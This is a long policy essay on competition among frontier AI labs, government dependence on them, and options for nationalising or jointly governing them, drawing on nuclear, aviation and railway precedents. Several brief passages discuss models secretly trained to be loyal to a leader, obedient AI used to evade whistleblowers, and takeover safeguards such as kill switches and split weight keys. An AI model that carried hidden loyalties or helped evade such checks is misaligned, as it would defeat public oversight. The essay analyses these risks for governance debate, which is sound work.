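The first draft of *Concentrating Intelligence*, by the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), described OpenAI as the clear leader in September 2023. They had to revise this account because fourteen months later, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4. Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that a newcomer with enough money can still enter the market.

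The leaders have since stayed close together. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability. These are selected scores from May 2026:

| Company | Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |

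OpenAI's standard models gained about a point a month between August 2025 and April 2026, so Meta, in fourth place, was roughly four months behind. On this index, Google took the lead from OpenAI in November 2025, lost it in December, regained it in February and lost it again in March. The margins of error overlapped each time, so the order among the top labs was partly due to chance.

By July, Anthropic may have moved ahead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports on 35 test results that Moonshot published for its new model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the tests but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Companies tend to pick tests on which their own models do well. Rankings of released models can also hide a lead, because a lab may hold back its best model, as Anthropic did when it limited access to Mythos.

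Anyone can download and run an open-weight model such as Kimi, so a government with a copy has a fallback that no supplier can withdraw. Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones vary with the test. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. In cyber capabilities, Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for tests they have seen, so the private results are probably the better guide.

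A six-month-old model is good enough for summarising letters, but it may be nearly useless for defending a network against an attacker who has the newest model. A ministry can therefore have a dozen possible suppliers for its paperwork and only two or three for its cyber command.

### Prices and market shares

When firms sell the same product, each can win customers by charging slightly less, until the price falls to the cost of supplying one more unit. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that selling access to AI models fits this theory unusually well, because the leading models perform alike and customers can easily compare them. OpenAI launched its o3 model at $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) and its better successor, GPT-5, at $1.25.

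In the summer of 2026 the leading labs had still made no broad price cuts in response to cheaper Chinese and open models, according to *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* by Ramp, which sells expense-management software. Ramp thought this was because few customers were leaving. By November OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly halved what they charged developers, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article. Customers' use kept growing, but their spending rose only 1.5 per cent over August and September, after rising 42 per cent in July. Spending rose another 1.65 per cent in October, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

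Market shares have shifted too. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, together took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. In March 2026, a survey of about 500 respondents, reported by SaaStr, found that 56 per cent of companies used OpenAI's models and planned to continue, against 48 per cent for Anthropic's and 40 per cent for Google's. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April among businesses that use Ramp, by 34.4 per cent to 32.3. By the summer, Anthropic led by 42.4 per cent to 39.5.

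Ramp counts paying customers but not how much each one spends. OpenAI was still far ahead by spending, with a share of about 56 per cent, in a survey of 100 large companies by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). According to The Decoder, which notes that a16z invests in OpenAI, the companies expected shares of 53 per cent for OpenAI and 18 per cent each for Anthropic and Google in 2026. Those three shares alone give 0.35 on the concentration index that Carril and Duggan used for defence mergers, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. The market is therefore concentrated even though its firms compete hard on price, and a buyer that loses one supplier has few others to choose from.

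### What it costs to change models

Many companies have changed models or added a second one. In 2024 OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50 to 34 per cent while Anthropic's doubled to 24 per cent, according to a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2024). Companies that switched gave security, price and performance as their most common reasons. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian) reports that 16 per cent of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic early in 2026, twice the share of a year before. Some may be trying out a second supplier before settling on one. Others give different teams different tools, which leaves them with a second supplier at little extra cost.

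Narayanan and Kapur think that switching between models costs very little, because routing software can send the same request to any of them. Switching becomes expensive as an organisation builds up stored conversations, indexed documents and automated procedures around a model, and as its staff learn one company's tools. The organisation may also have signed a multi-year contract or paid in advance. Narayanan and Kapur expect labs to encourage this dependence because it would let them charge more than the cost of running a model. They point to Claude Tag, a 2026 Anthropic product that works inside a team much like an employee and could accumulate knowledge that nobody has written down.

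Suppose an agency pays $20 million a year for a model and has automated 300 tasks with it. Testing and repairing each task on a new model costs $40,000, and retraining 5,000 staff costs $400 each, so switching would cost $14 million. If the agency plans five years ahead, its supplier can charge up to $2.8 million a year more than a rival, or 14 per cent, before switching saves the agency money. If the agency keeps its own tests and stores its records in a form any model can use, each task might cost only $10,000 to move. Switching would then cost $5 million, and the supplier could charge only $1 million a year more than a rival.

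Suppliers must also be vetted before they can do classified work. If vetting takes 18 months, as Anthropic's did, a new lab might match the best models within a year and still be waiting for clearance. A defence ministry's practical alternatives are therefore the suppliers it has already cleared.

### Chips, factories and cloud computing

Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, so their conclusion covers only the models. Some suppliers of these would be far harder to replace than the companies that make the models.

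| What a lab needs | Main suppliers | What replacing them involves |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Moving data and software, and finding spare capacity |
| Chip designs | Nvidia, with Google and others designing their own | Rewriting software made for Nvidia's chips |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, in Taiwan | Building a factory over several years, for tens of billions of dollars |
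| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, in the Netherlands | No other company sells them |

In early 2024 Nvidia had an estimated 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, according to Korinek and Vipra. Google's own chips now compete with Nvidia's, but TSMC makes the most advanced chips for both companies using ASML's machines. Competition between chip designers therefore gives a buyer no protection if a war or blockade closes TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The American government's stake in Intel, which penalises the company for giving up control of its factories, makes more sense as an attempt to keep another manufacturer in business than as an investment in AI.

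Losing some suppliers would affect a government sooner than losing others. If new chips stopped arriving, installed chips would keep working for years, although labs would struggle to train larger models. If a cloud company cut off its service, the work running there would stop that day.

The cloud companies also own or finance many of the labs. Microsoft was for a time OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use that position to strangle OpenAI. Google sells computing to Anthropic, holds shares in it and makes the rival Gemini models. An agency that replaced Claude with Gemini as insurance might still depend on Google. It should therefore check where each model runs before counting two labs as two suppliers.

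### Labs that lose money

Price competition protects buyers but can bankrupt their suppliers. OpenAI reportedly lost $38.5 billion in 2025. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made another very large loss, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Anthropic, however, has had a profitable quarter and in mid-November was about to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, so investors do not expect the whole industry to collapse.

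Companies may put $4–8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and Narayanan and Kapur estimate the revenue needed to recover it. Recovering $4 trillion over five years would take $800 billion of profit a year, or $16 trillion of annual revenue at a 5 per cent margin. Recovering $8 trillion would take $32 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's annual output. At a 30 per cent margin, which successful software companies can earn, the required revenue falls to between $2.7 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. To earn margins that high, the labs want products that customers find hard to leave.

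Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power would be useful for the same reason patents are. If every lab charged only the cost of running its model, none could recover the cost of training the next one. They would therefore leave the model market unregulated for now. A government buyer might accept somewhat higher prices if doing so kept three labs solvent, much as the Air Force paid more at first to have two engine makers.

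If a lab failed, American bankruptcy law would probably let it keep operating while it looked for a buyer. A government that ran the model on its own computers could go on using it, but an agency that reached the model over the internet would depend on whoever took over the service. Neither could count on an improved version. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, new owners bought the fibre-optic cables cheaply and used them for decades, whereas a frontier model is out of date within months. A buyer, or a state that nationalised the lab, would have to start paying for the next model almost at once.

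The labs could also fail together, since they face the same falling prices and the same training costs. Their customers would then all look for replacements at once, while the remaining labs were short of computing capacity. The most likely survivors are companies such as Google and Meta, which can pay for AI out of advertising revenue.

### How several suppliers could become one

Korinek and Vipra saw a risk that the cost of staying at the frontier would grow faster than the market. They cite an estimate that computing spending on the leading models had roughly tripled each year. If labs share the market equally, the total money left after running costs starts at 60 and doubles each year, and each lab's cost of competing starts at 10 and triples each year, then the market can support six labs at first but only one after three years.

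| Year | Money left after running costs | Cost for each lab to compete | Labs the market can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 120 | 30 | 4 |
| 2 | 240 | 90 | 2 |
| 3 | 480 | 270 | 1 |

If both amounts tripled, there would still be room for six. The stall in business spending in the autumn of 2026 is a bad sign for the smaller labs if it lasts, though it followed price cuts and may not last. Labs that could no longer afford to compete would license other companies' models or make deals for other companies to hire their staff. Microsoft hired most of the start-up Inflection's employees in 2024, and Korinek and Vipra think rising costs played an important part in that deal.

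AI that speeds up its own development could produce a single leader faster. Suppose lab A is six months ahead of lab B. With A's better model, its researchers do 18 months of ordinary work in a year, while B's researchers do 14.4 months' worth with theirs. After a year, A's lead has grown from 6 months of work to 9.6. The better A's model becomes, the faster the lead grows, unless further progress also becomes much harder. B can still catch up if it learns enough from A's published work, former employees and the outputs of A's released models.

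This process has partly begun, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Narayanan and Kapur still consider a runaway leader highly implausible, and the close scores of early 2026 support them so far. If they are wrong, the gap between the best model and the second best should widen over several releases, on private tests as well as public ones. Officials would also need to test unreleased models, because a lab with a decisive lead might prefer to keep its best model for its own use.

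Lock-in would look different, because rival models could remain just as good. Customers would stay with a supplier after a better or cheaper model appeared, and fewer businesses would pay two suppliers. Prices would stop falling even though each answer cost less to produce. An agency can check how locked in it is by moving a few real tasks to another model each year and recording the time and money this takes.

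A government can also reduce its own choice of suppliers. Four American companies were within about four points of one another in Epoch AI's May scores. The Pentagon left itself with three by excluding Anthropic, and it would have two if another refused its terms.

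## Who holds the owner or the regulator to account?

A government with few AI suppliers left may decide to own one or to regulate them all more tightly. Either step moves decision-making power from company executives to officials, and both groups can abuse it.

The argument against leaving frontier AI in private hands has four premises:

1. Frontier AI will affect matters that concern everyone, such as how armies choose targets and which jobs survive.
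2. Laws and contracts leave many of these matters open, so whoever controls the models decides them.
3. At a private lab, a few executives and directors have this control, and voters can neither choose nor dismiss them.
4. People who decide such matters should answer to the public.

The second premise needs the most qualification, because executives have the last word only while the legislature has not acted and customers cannot get an equivalent model elsewhere. Even if all four premises hold, they support public control, which Congress could establish by law without buying a company. Advocates of ownership can reply that Congress may take years to pass a law, while labs release new models every few months.

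The argument against putting frontier AI in the hands of the state runs as follows:

1. A leader who wants to break the law needs many people's help, and any of them can refuse or go to the press.
2. Capable AI could do much of their work, and its owner could train it not to object.
3. An executive branch with its own lab would not have to persuade a company to build such a system.
4. Courts, legislatures and elections take months or years to stop an abuse, which might be too late.

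Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 people, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 87 per cent. If AI reduces the number needed to 10, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

A private owner could also use obedient AI to avoid exposure, although a company has no army and the state can arrest its executives. Private ownership protects the public from an improper government request only if every capable lab refuses it. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, other labs soon made deals with the Pentagon.

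### One agency as owner, promoter and regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the United States government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology, including ownership of the material that fuels reactors and bombs, and allowed no private commercial use. A five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the programme, mainly to make weapons.

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, largely because it feared that the Soviet Union would develop it first. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept its weapons work and took on two more jobs, promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker, who was the official historian of the agency that later took over regulation, considers the three jobs incompatible in many respects (*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, 2000).

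From 1955 the AEC offered companies research in its own laboratories, subsidies and seven years' free use of government-owned nuclear fuel. Congress, which was supposed to oversee the AEC, wanted it to go faster. In 1956 two members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy proposed a bill for the AEC to build six reactors itself. The bill narrowly failed, but it gave the commissioners a strong reason to show quick results from private industry.

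In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he intended to attend the ground-breaking. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor and offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence. In August the commissioners approved construction three to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before running the reactor.

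Trade unions sued, and an appeals court overturned the permit, but the Supreme Court restored it in 1961. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant flow and some of the fuel melted, though no significant amount of radioactivity escaped.

The dispute led to a useful reform in 1957, when Congress required the AEC to hold public hearings on reactor applications and the expert panel to publish its reports on them. The AEC disliked these rules but accepted them because the same bill gave reactor owners $500 million of government insurance, on top of the $60 million that private insurers would provide.

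The AEC still tried to hide bad news. In late 1970 and early 1971 its researchers tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long, and about 90 per cent of the water escaped without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the test did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from the Joint Committee, because it feared delays to new plants and to its breeder programme, to which it had already moved money from safety research.

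In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". The commission's new chairman, James Schlesinger, did not appeal, and told the industry that the agency would now act as a referee and stop fighting the industry's battles.

Some of the AEC's troubles came from understaffing rather than from its conflicting jobs. Between 1965 and 1970 its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by only about 50 per cent. Walker also credits it with conscientious regulation and cautious engineering standards.

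Congressional staff considered separating promotion from regulation in the 1950s, but they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit experts. Congress separated them in 1974, partly because President Nixon wanted faster licensing during the energy crisis. Two agencies replaced the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian safety. The other agency took over research and weapons work and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

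### The cost of the weapons plants

The Atomic Energy Commission licensed private reactors, but no outside body licensed the commission's own weapons plants. Decades of production contaminated soil, groundwater and thousands of buildings. The U.S. Treasury's *Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) puts the Department of Energy's remaining clean-up and disposal costs at $538.6 billion as of September 2025. That estimate excludes clean-up at sites where no feasible method exists yet, and some of the monitoring that will continue after 2100.

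The Department of Energy had finished cleanup work at 92 of its 107 sites by 2026, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), but the remaining 15 include the old plutonium works at Hanford.

Private contractors ran most of the plants, and private chemical works polluted their surroundings too, so public ownership was not the only cause of the contamination. But it did delay outside enforcement. The AEC and its successors claimed the right to manage their own waste until 1984, when a federal court ruled that hazardous-waste law applied to a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Congress did not give the states clear power to fine federal sites until 1992.

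The Environmental Protection Agency and state regulators now negotiate binding clean-up agreements with the department. These agreements can also be wasteful. Experts told the GAO that the department had passed over a cheaper, technically sound treatment for one type of waste in Idaho because of an existing agreement with regulators. The department spent years on another method and then suspended it.

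Outside auditors provide a further check. The Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) records that KPMG qualified its audit opinion because of the clean-up estimates for Hanford and three other locations. A year earlier, the department could not adequately support $39.1 billion of its estimate, according to GAO (2025). An audit can show that a figure is unreliable, but this one came decades after the damage.

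### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner is the private counterpart. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the software relied on only one.

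The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017. It lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House bill takes aim at FAA's delegation of oversight to Boeing* (2020), Boeing made MCAS more aggressive late in the programme, and the FAA engineers responsible for approving it did not understand the change. Boeing employees acting for the FAA gave the final approval.

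These employees depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. A statement published by the House Transportation Committee (2020) cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of respondents said they felt "undue pressure" from Boeing's managers.

Investigators disagreed about how much of the system was at fault. The House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and said Boeing had captured the FAA. An expert panel had earlier argued against dismantling delegation, which it considered part of the world's safest aviation system, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*.

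In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the rules did not ensure that Boeing employees doing certification work on the FAA's behalf were independent. An unsafe aircraft could therefore pass even when the process was followed, which is worse for the FAA than a breach of the rules would have been.

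Boeing faced consequences for its failure much sooner than the nuclear agencies did. Many countries grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, before the FAA acted. Boeing dismissed its chief executive in December 2019, and in 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. By contrast, taxpayers pay for the Hanford cleanup. But Boeing's penalties came only after the crashes, and a lab whose model caused a much larger disaster might be unable to pay for the damage.

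The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and 787s in 2022 (AviationPros, *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*). It returned part of this authority in September 2025 and the rest in July 2026, after eight months of data on production quality (FAA, 2026). Control over these certificates applies to finished aircraft and cannot correct a dangerous design that the FAA has already approved.

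An AI regulator that relied on a lab's own tests would be in the FAA's position. It would need engineers who could repeat the tests and who did not expect to work for the lab afterwards.

### One AI project or several

Some plans for AI would merge the leading Western labs into a single government-led project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought examine the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They conclude that the overall effect of a merger is very unclear, but that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

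A merger would end the race between the Western labs, but teams inside one project might still compete, and regulators could slow a race between separate companies. Rival labs also have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

The effect on the race with China depends on the size of the American lead, because a country far ahead can pause and still stay ahead. In the invented example below, the United States is 24 months from building AGI and China is 30 months away.

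| What happens | United States arrives after | China arrives after | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs stay separate | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| The American labs pool their chips | 20 months | 30 months | 10 months |
| China responds by pooling its chips | 20 months | 25 months | 5 months |
| Bureaucracy also slows the American project | 23 months | 25 months | 2 months |

The lead could disappear if China stole the model's weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run it. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, and if it grew very large it would have more staff and buildings to protect. The government could instead require every lab to meet high security standards, as it does with arms makers.

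Hadshar and Davidson worry most about a seizure of power. A small group inside a project might train its models to be secretly loyal to a leader. If there were several labs, some outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose this. A single project could also keep its best system for itself, whereas competing labs have to sell theirs to keep up. Since there is only one president, a single project would probably have closer ties to the White House than any one of several labs.

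Their conclusion depends on how likely each danger is. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher, and that only a single project could pause development, could accept their reasoning and still prefer centralisation.

Hadshar and Davidson reject the claim that rising costs will force a merger anyway, because two projects can split the revenue and both survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. They also suggest a compromise in which a central body would do only the basic training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

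### Sharing control among allies

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes dividing control among governments, as in Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) had argued that this commercial precedent suits AI better than the Manhattan Project. One reason for such plans is the fear, discussed in Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice.

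In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes a detailed design, though he expects many of the details to be wrong. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found the project, ban the training of frontier models outside it, and hire one or more companies to do the work.

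| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 per cent |
| The other eight founders together | 15 per cent |
| Countries that agree to stop training frontier models | 10 per cent |
| Later investors, including companies, which could not vote | 23 per cent |

With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the models and when to release them, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision but would need at least five other founders to pass one.

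The plan also includes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. But the weights have to be decrypted while the model runs, so a country that seized a working data centre might get round the encryption. If any one government could use the switches alone, it could threaten to stop the project to get its way, which would be a new form of hold-up.

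MacAskill tentatively prefers this plan to a purely American project or to regulated private labs. He expects that a monopoly would leave more time to deal with dangerous models, and that the allies would restrain an American president. He concedes that the plan could be bureaucratic and could concentrate power more than regulated competition would.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would start with a pilot project and gradually absorb other frontier work. He argues that the partnership would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or by big technology companies. He expected that, as training costs rose, only the richest companies and states would be able to afford frontier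 development.

Belfield would add an International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog, to check that countries regulate their labs. Countries that did not comply could not import advanced chips. The agency would also promote AI research and share its benefits. Separate bodies for oversight and promotion would be safer, because the conflict between those roles damaged the AEC.

### Safeguards for each arrangement

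| Safeguard | If the state owns the lab | If private companies own the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regulator | A body outside the ministry that runs the lab, with power to stop a release | Inspectors whom the labs do not employ |
| Legislative control | Legal limits on how the executive may use the models, and a budget that the legislature can cut | A law that lists the orders a lab must accept and the uses it may refuse |
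| Audit | Auditors with clearance to examine secret work | Access to unreleased models and test results |
| Courts | A right to sue the government, even over secret programmes | Liability for harm, and a right to challenge officials' orders |
| More than one supplier | An independent lab able to check the public one | Several capable labs, so that officials can drop one |

A separate regulator can lose its independence. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners without giving a specific reason. A regulator of a state-owned lab would be especially vulnerable to this, because the president would be in charge of both the lab and the regulator.

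Legislators can also become promoters of what they oversee, as the Joint Committee did, so the committee that funds a public lab should not be its only overseer. Courts are slow and often defer to the executive on national security. Even in the Anthropic cases, which moved quickly, the first final judgment came almost six months after the designation.

Auditors and regulators also need people outside the lab who understand its work. Nationalising every leading lab would leave few such people, and a private monopoly could do the same. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring a dominant lab to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. If effective computing power grew tenfold each year, the rivals would be about a year behind, which might be close enough to recognise a dangerous model or one with a hidden loyalty.

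## What nationalising an AI lab would take in law, money and people

A government that wants a public lab at the frontier has to build one or take one over. The American government could lawfully take over a leading lab only if Congress authorised it and the Treasury paid the owners, and even then it could not make the researchers stay.

### What the owners could claim

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts normally read this as fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. Ackerman's plan to pay the owners of AI companies nothing would therefore fail in court unless the companies had become worthless.

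A compulsory purchase prevents hold-up over the price of the company, however, because the owners could not charge extra for the government's urgent need. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner of a tugboat requisitioned during the Second World War could not claim the part of its market price that the government's own wartime demand had created.

A government that takes over a business temporarily may owe its owner more than rent. In 1942 the US Army took over a laundry in Omaha, ran it for more than three years, and stopped serving its regular customers. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could also claim compensation for the customers it had lost. A state that ran an AI lab during an emergency and then returned it could face the same claim.

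### Why the president needs Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running because steelworkers were about to strike. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to give such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. The government returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for seven weeks.

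Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has since had more influence than the majority opinion. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. He put the steel seizure in the weakest group because Congress had set other procedures.

A president who seized an AI lab today would be in much the same position. The Defense Production Act no longer allows requisition, and its compulsory orders leave a company under its own managers. One older power, in the military draft law, still lets the president seize a plant, mine or other facility whose owner refuses a compulsory order, but only for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme. A model that millions of civilians use hardly fits that description, and much of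 the equipment that runs it belongs to cloud companies.

### A tax paid in shares

Senator Sanders's bill would avoid the *Youngstown* problem, because Congress would order the transfer of shares. But it would pay the owners nothing. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that this is confiscation, because shares are private property and seizing half of them is a taking, just as seizing half a house would be. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that requiring a landlord to let a cable company use a small part of her roof was a taking. He adds that if calling a seizure a tax were enough to avoid compensation, the government could take anyone's home as a tax payable in land-use rights.

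The best reply comes from Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose proposal Sanders adopted. Writing for the LPE Project, they argue that a tax need not be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to make oyster packers hand over a tenth of their empty shells, because shells were ordinary articles of commerce. The bill also would not take any shareholder's existing shares, since the companies would pay the tax by issuing new ones.

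Giving the state new shares instead of seizing existing ones makes little economic difference. Doubling the number of shares and giving the new ones to the state halves an investor's voting power and the value of her holding, just as seizing half of her shares would. A court that looked at the economic result would treat the two alike.

A more recent case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), helps Somin more than *Loretto* does. Federal rules had made raisin growers give up part of their crop to support prices, 47 per cent of it in one season, and the Supreme Court held that this was a taking. But the raisin rules were not a tax and Maryland's shell levy was, so neither case settles the question of company shares. Shares also carry votes, unlike raisins or shells, and Somin relies on the fact that Sanders openly wants control as well as money.

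Congress could weaken this objection by setting the tax in cash and letting companies pay in shares instead. But a lab worth $1.5 trillion would owe about $750 billion, which it could not raise in cash, so it would have little real choice. Supporters would also have to show that the tax falls on an activity. If courts treated it as a tax on owning property, the Constitution would require Congress to divide it among the states by population, which would be almost impossible with shares.

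The Treasury gets the shares for nothing if the transfer is a valid tax, but owes their full value if it is a taking. Bearer-Friend and Polcz put the government's half at $7 trillion. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* puts half of the seven largest AI companies at about $2.5 trillion. The bill could cover companies well beyond the labs, such as Amazon and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

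A voluntary sale of shares would largely avoid the Takings Clause. President Trump has used this approach with Intel and other companies, and Somin finds it less obviously unconstitutional than Sanders's. Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that such a deal is voluntary when the company also needs federal contracts and permits, and say no clear government-wide law authorises the existing deals.

### Railways, jet engines and shipyards

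The largest American takeover was temporary. In December 1917, with wartime freight jamming the lines, President Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 law that allowed this during a war. The companies still owned the railways while the government ran them. In March 1918 Congress promised each company a yearly payment based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and the return of its railway within 21 months of the peace.

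The payments came to about $900 million a year. Wages and fuel costs rose faster than fares and freight charges, and federal control cost taxpayers more than $1 billion in all. The rail unions wanted the government to buy the lines, but Congress returned them to their owners in March 1920 and guaranteed the owners' income for another six months.

The railway formula would not suit an AI lab. OpenAI has averaged a large loss over the past three years, so its shareholders would get nothing under the formula, and a court would have to work out a fair rent another way.

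Britain took over Rolls-Royce after the company went bankrupt in February 1971. Rolls-Royce had agreed to supply its new RB211 engine to Lockheed at a fixed price, and developing the engine cost far more than it had expected. Within about two weeks of the bankruptcy, Parliament authorised the government to buy the parts of the business that mattered to defence and aviation. The state bought these assets from the receiver, who was running the company for its creditors, and did not take on the old debts. It also negotiated a higher price with Lockheed, which had designed its TriStar airliner around the engine and had no ready substitute.

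The government kept Rolls-Royce for 16 years and sold it in 1987 for about £1.36 billion. Taxpayers had paid for years of development on its RB211 engine that private lenders would not finance. By the time of the sale the RB211 was a commercial success, and the company's later large engines descend from it. Schneier and Sanders would also have the state wait for a lab to collapse before taking it over, but a failed lab's models would not stay saleable for decades as the RB211 did.

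In 1977 Britain nationalised companies that had not failed. The Labour Party had promised in 1974 to nationalise the main aircraft and shipbuilding firms, and after a long fight Parliament passed the Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act that March. The Act created British Aerospace and British Shipbuilders. Owners were paid in government bonds, based on what their shares would have been worth on the stock market between September 1973 and February 1974. Consumer prices rose by more than 70 per cent between then and the takeover, and the Act made no allowance for this.

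Several owners, including the shipbuilder Sir William Lithgow, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled against them in *Lithgow and Others v. United Kingdom* (1986). It held that the right to property does not always guarantee full market value, and that it would accept a legislature's compensation terms unless they were plainly unreasonable.

American courts would probably not accept such terms. Investors valued Anthropic at less than $20 billion in early 2024, so a law that copied the 1977 method would pay Anthropic's owners little more than 1 per cent of the price at which the company sold shares in November 2026.

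### The bill for a leading lab

Anthropic is the easiest lab to price because its shares now trade publicly. It sold shares at $83 each in November, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). On 1 December they traded above $110, up from about $82 a week before, which added about $500 billion to the cost of buying the whole company.

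Congress authorised about $900 billion for national defence in fiscal year 2026. The table compares that sum with the cost of buying Anthropic at several share prices, and shows the yearly interest if the Treasury borrowed the purchase price at 5 per cent.

| Share price | Cost of the company | Years of defence spending | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|
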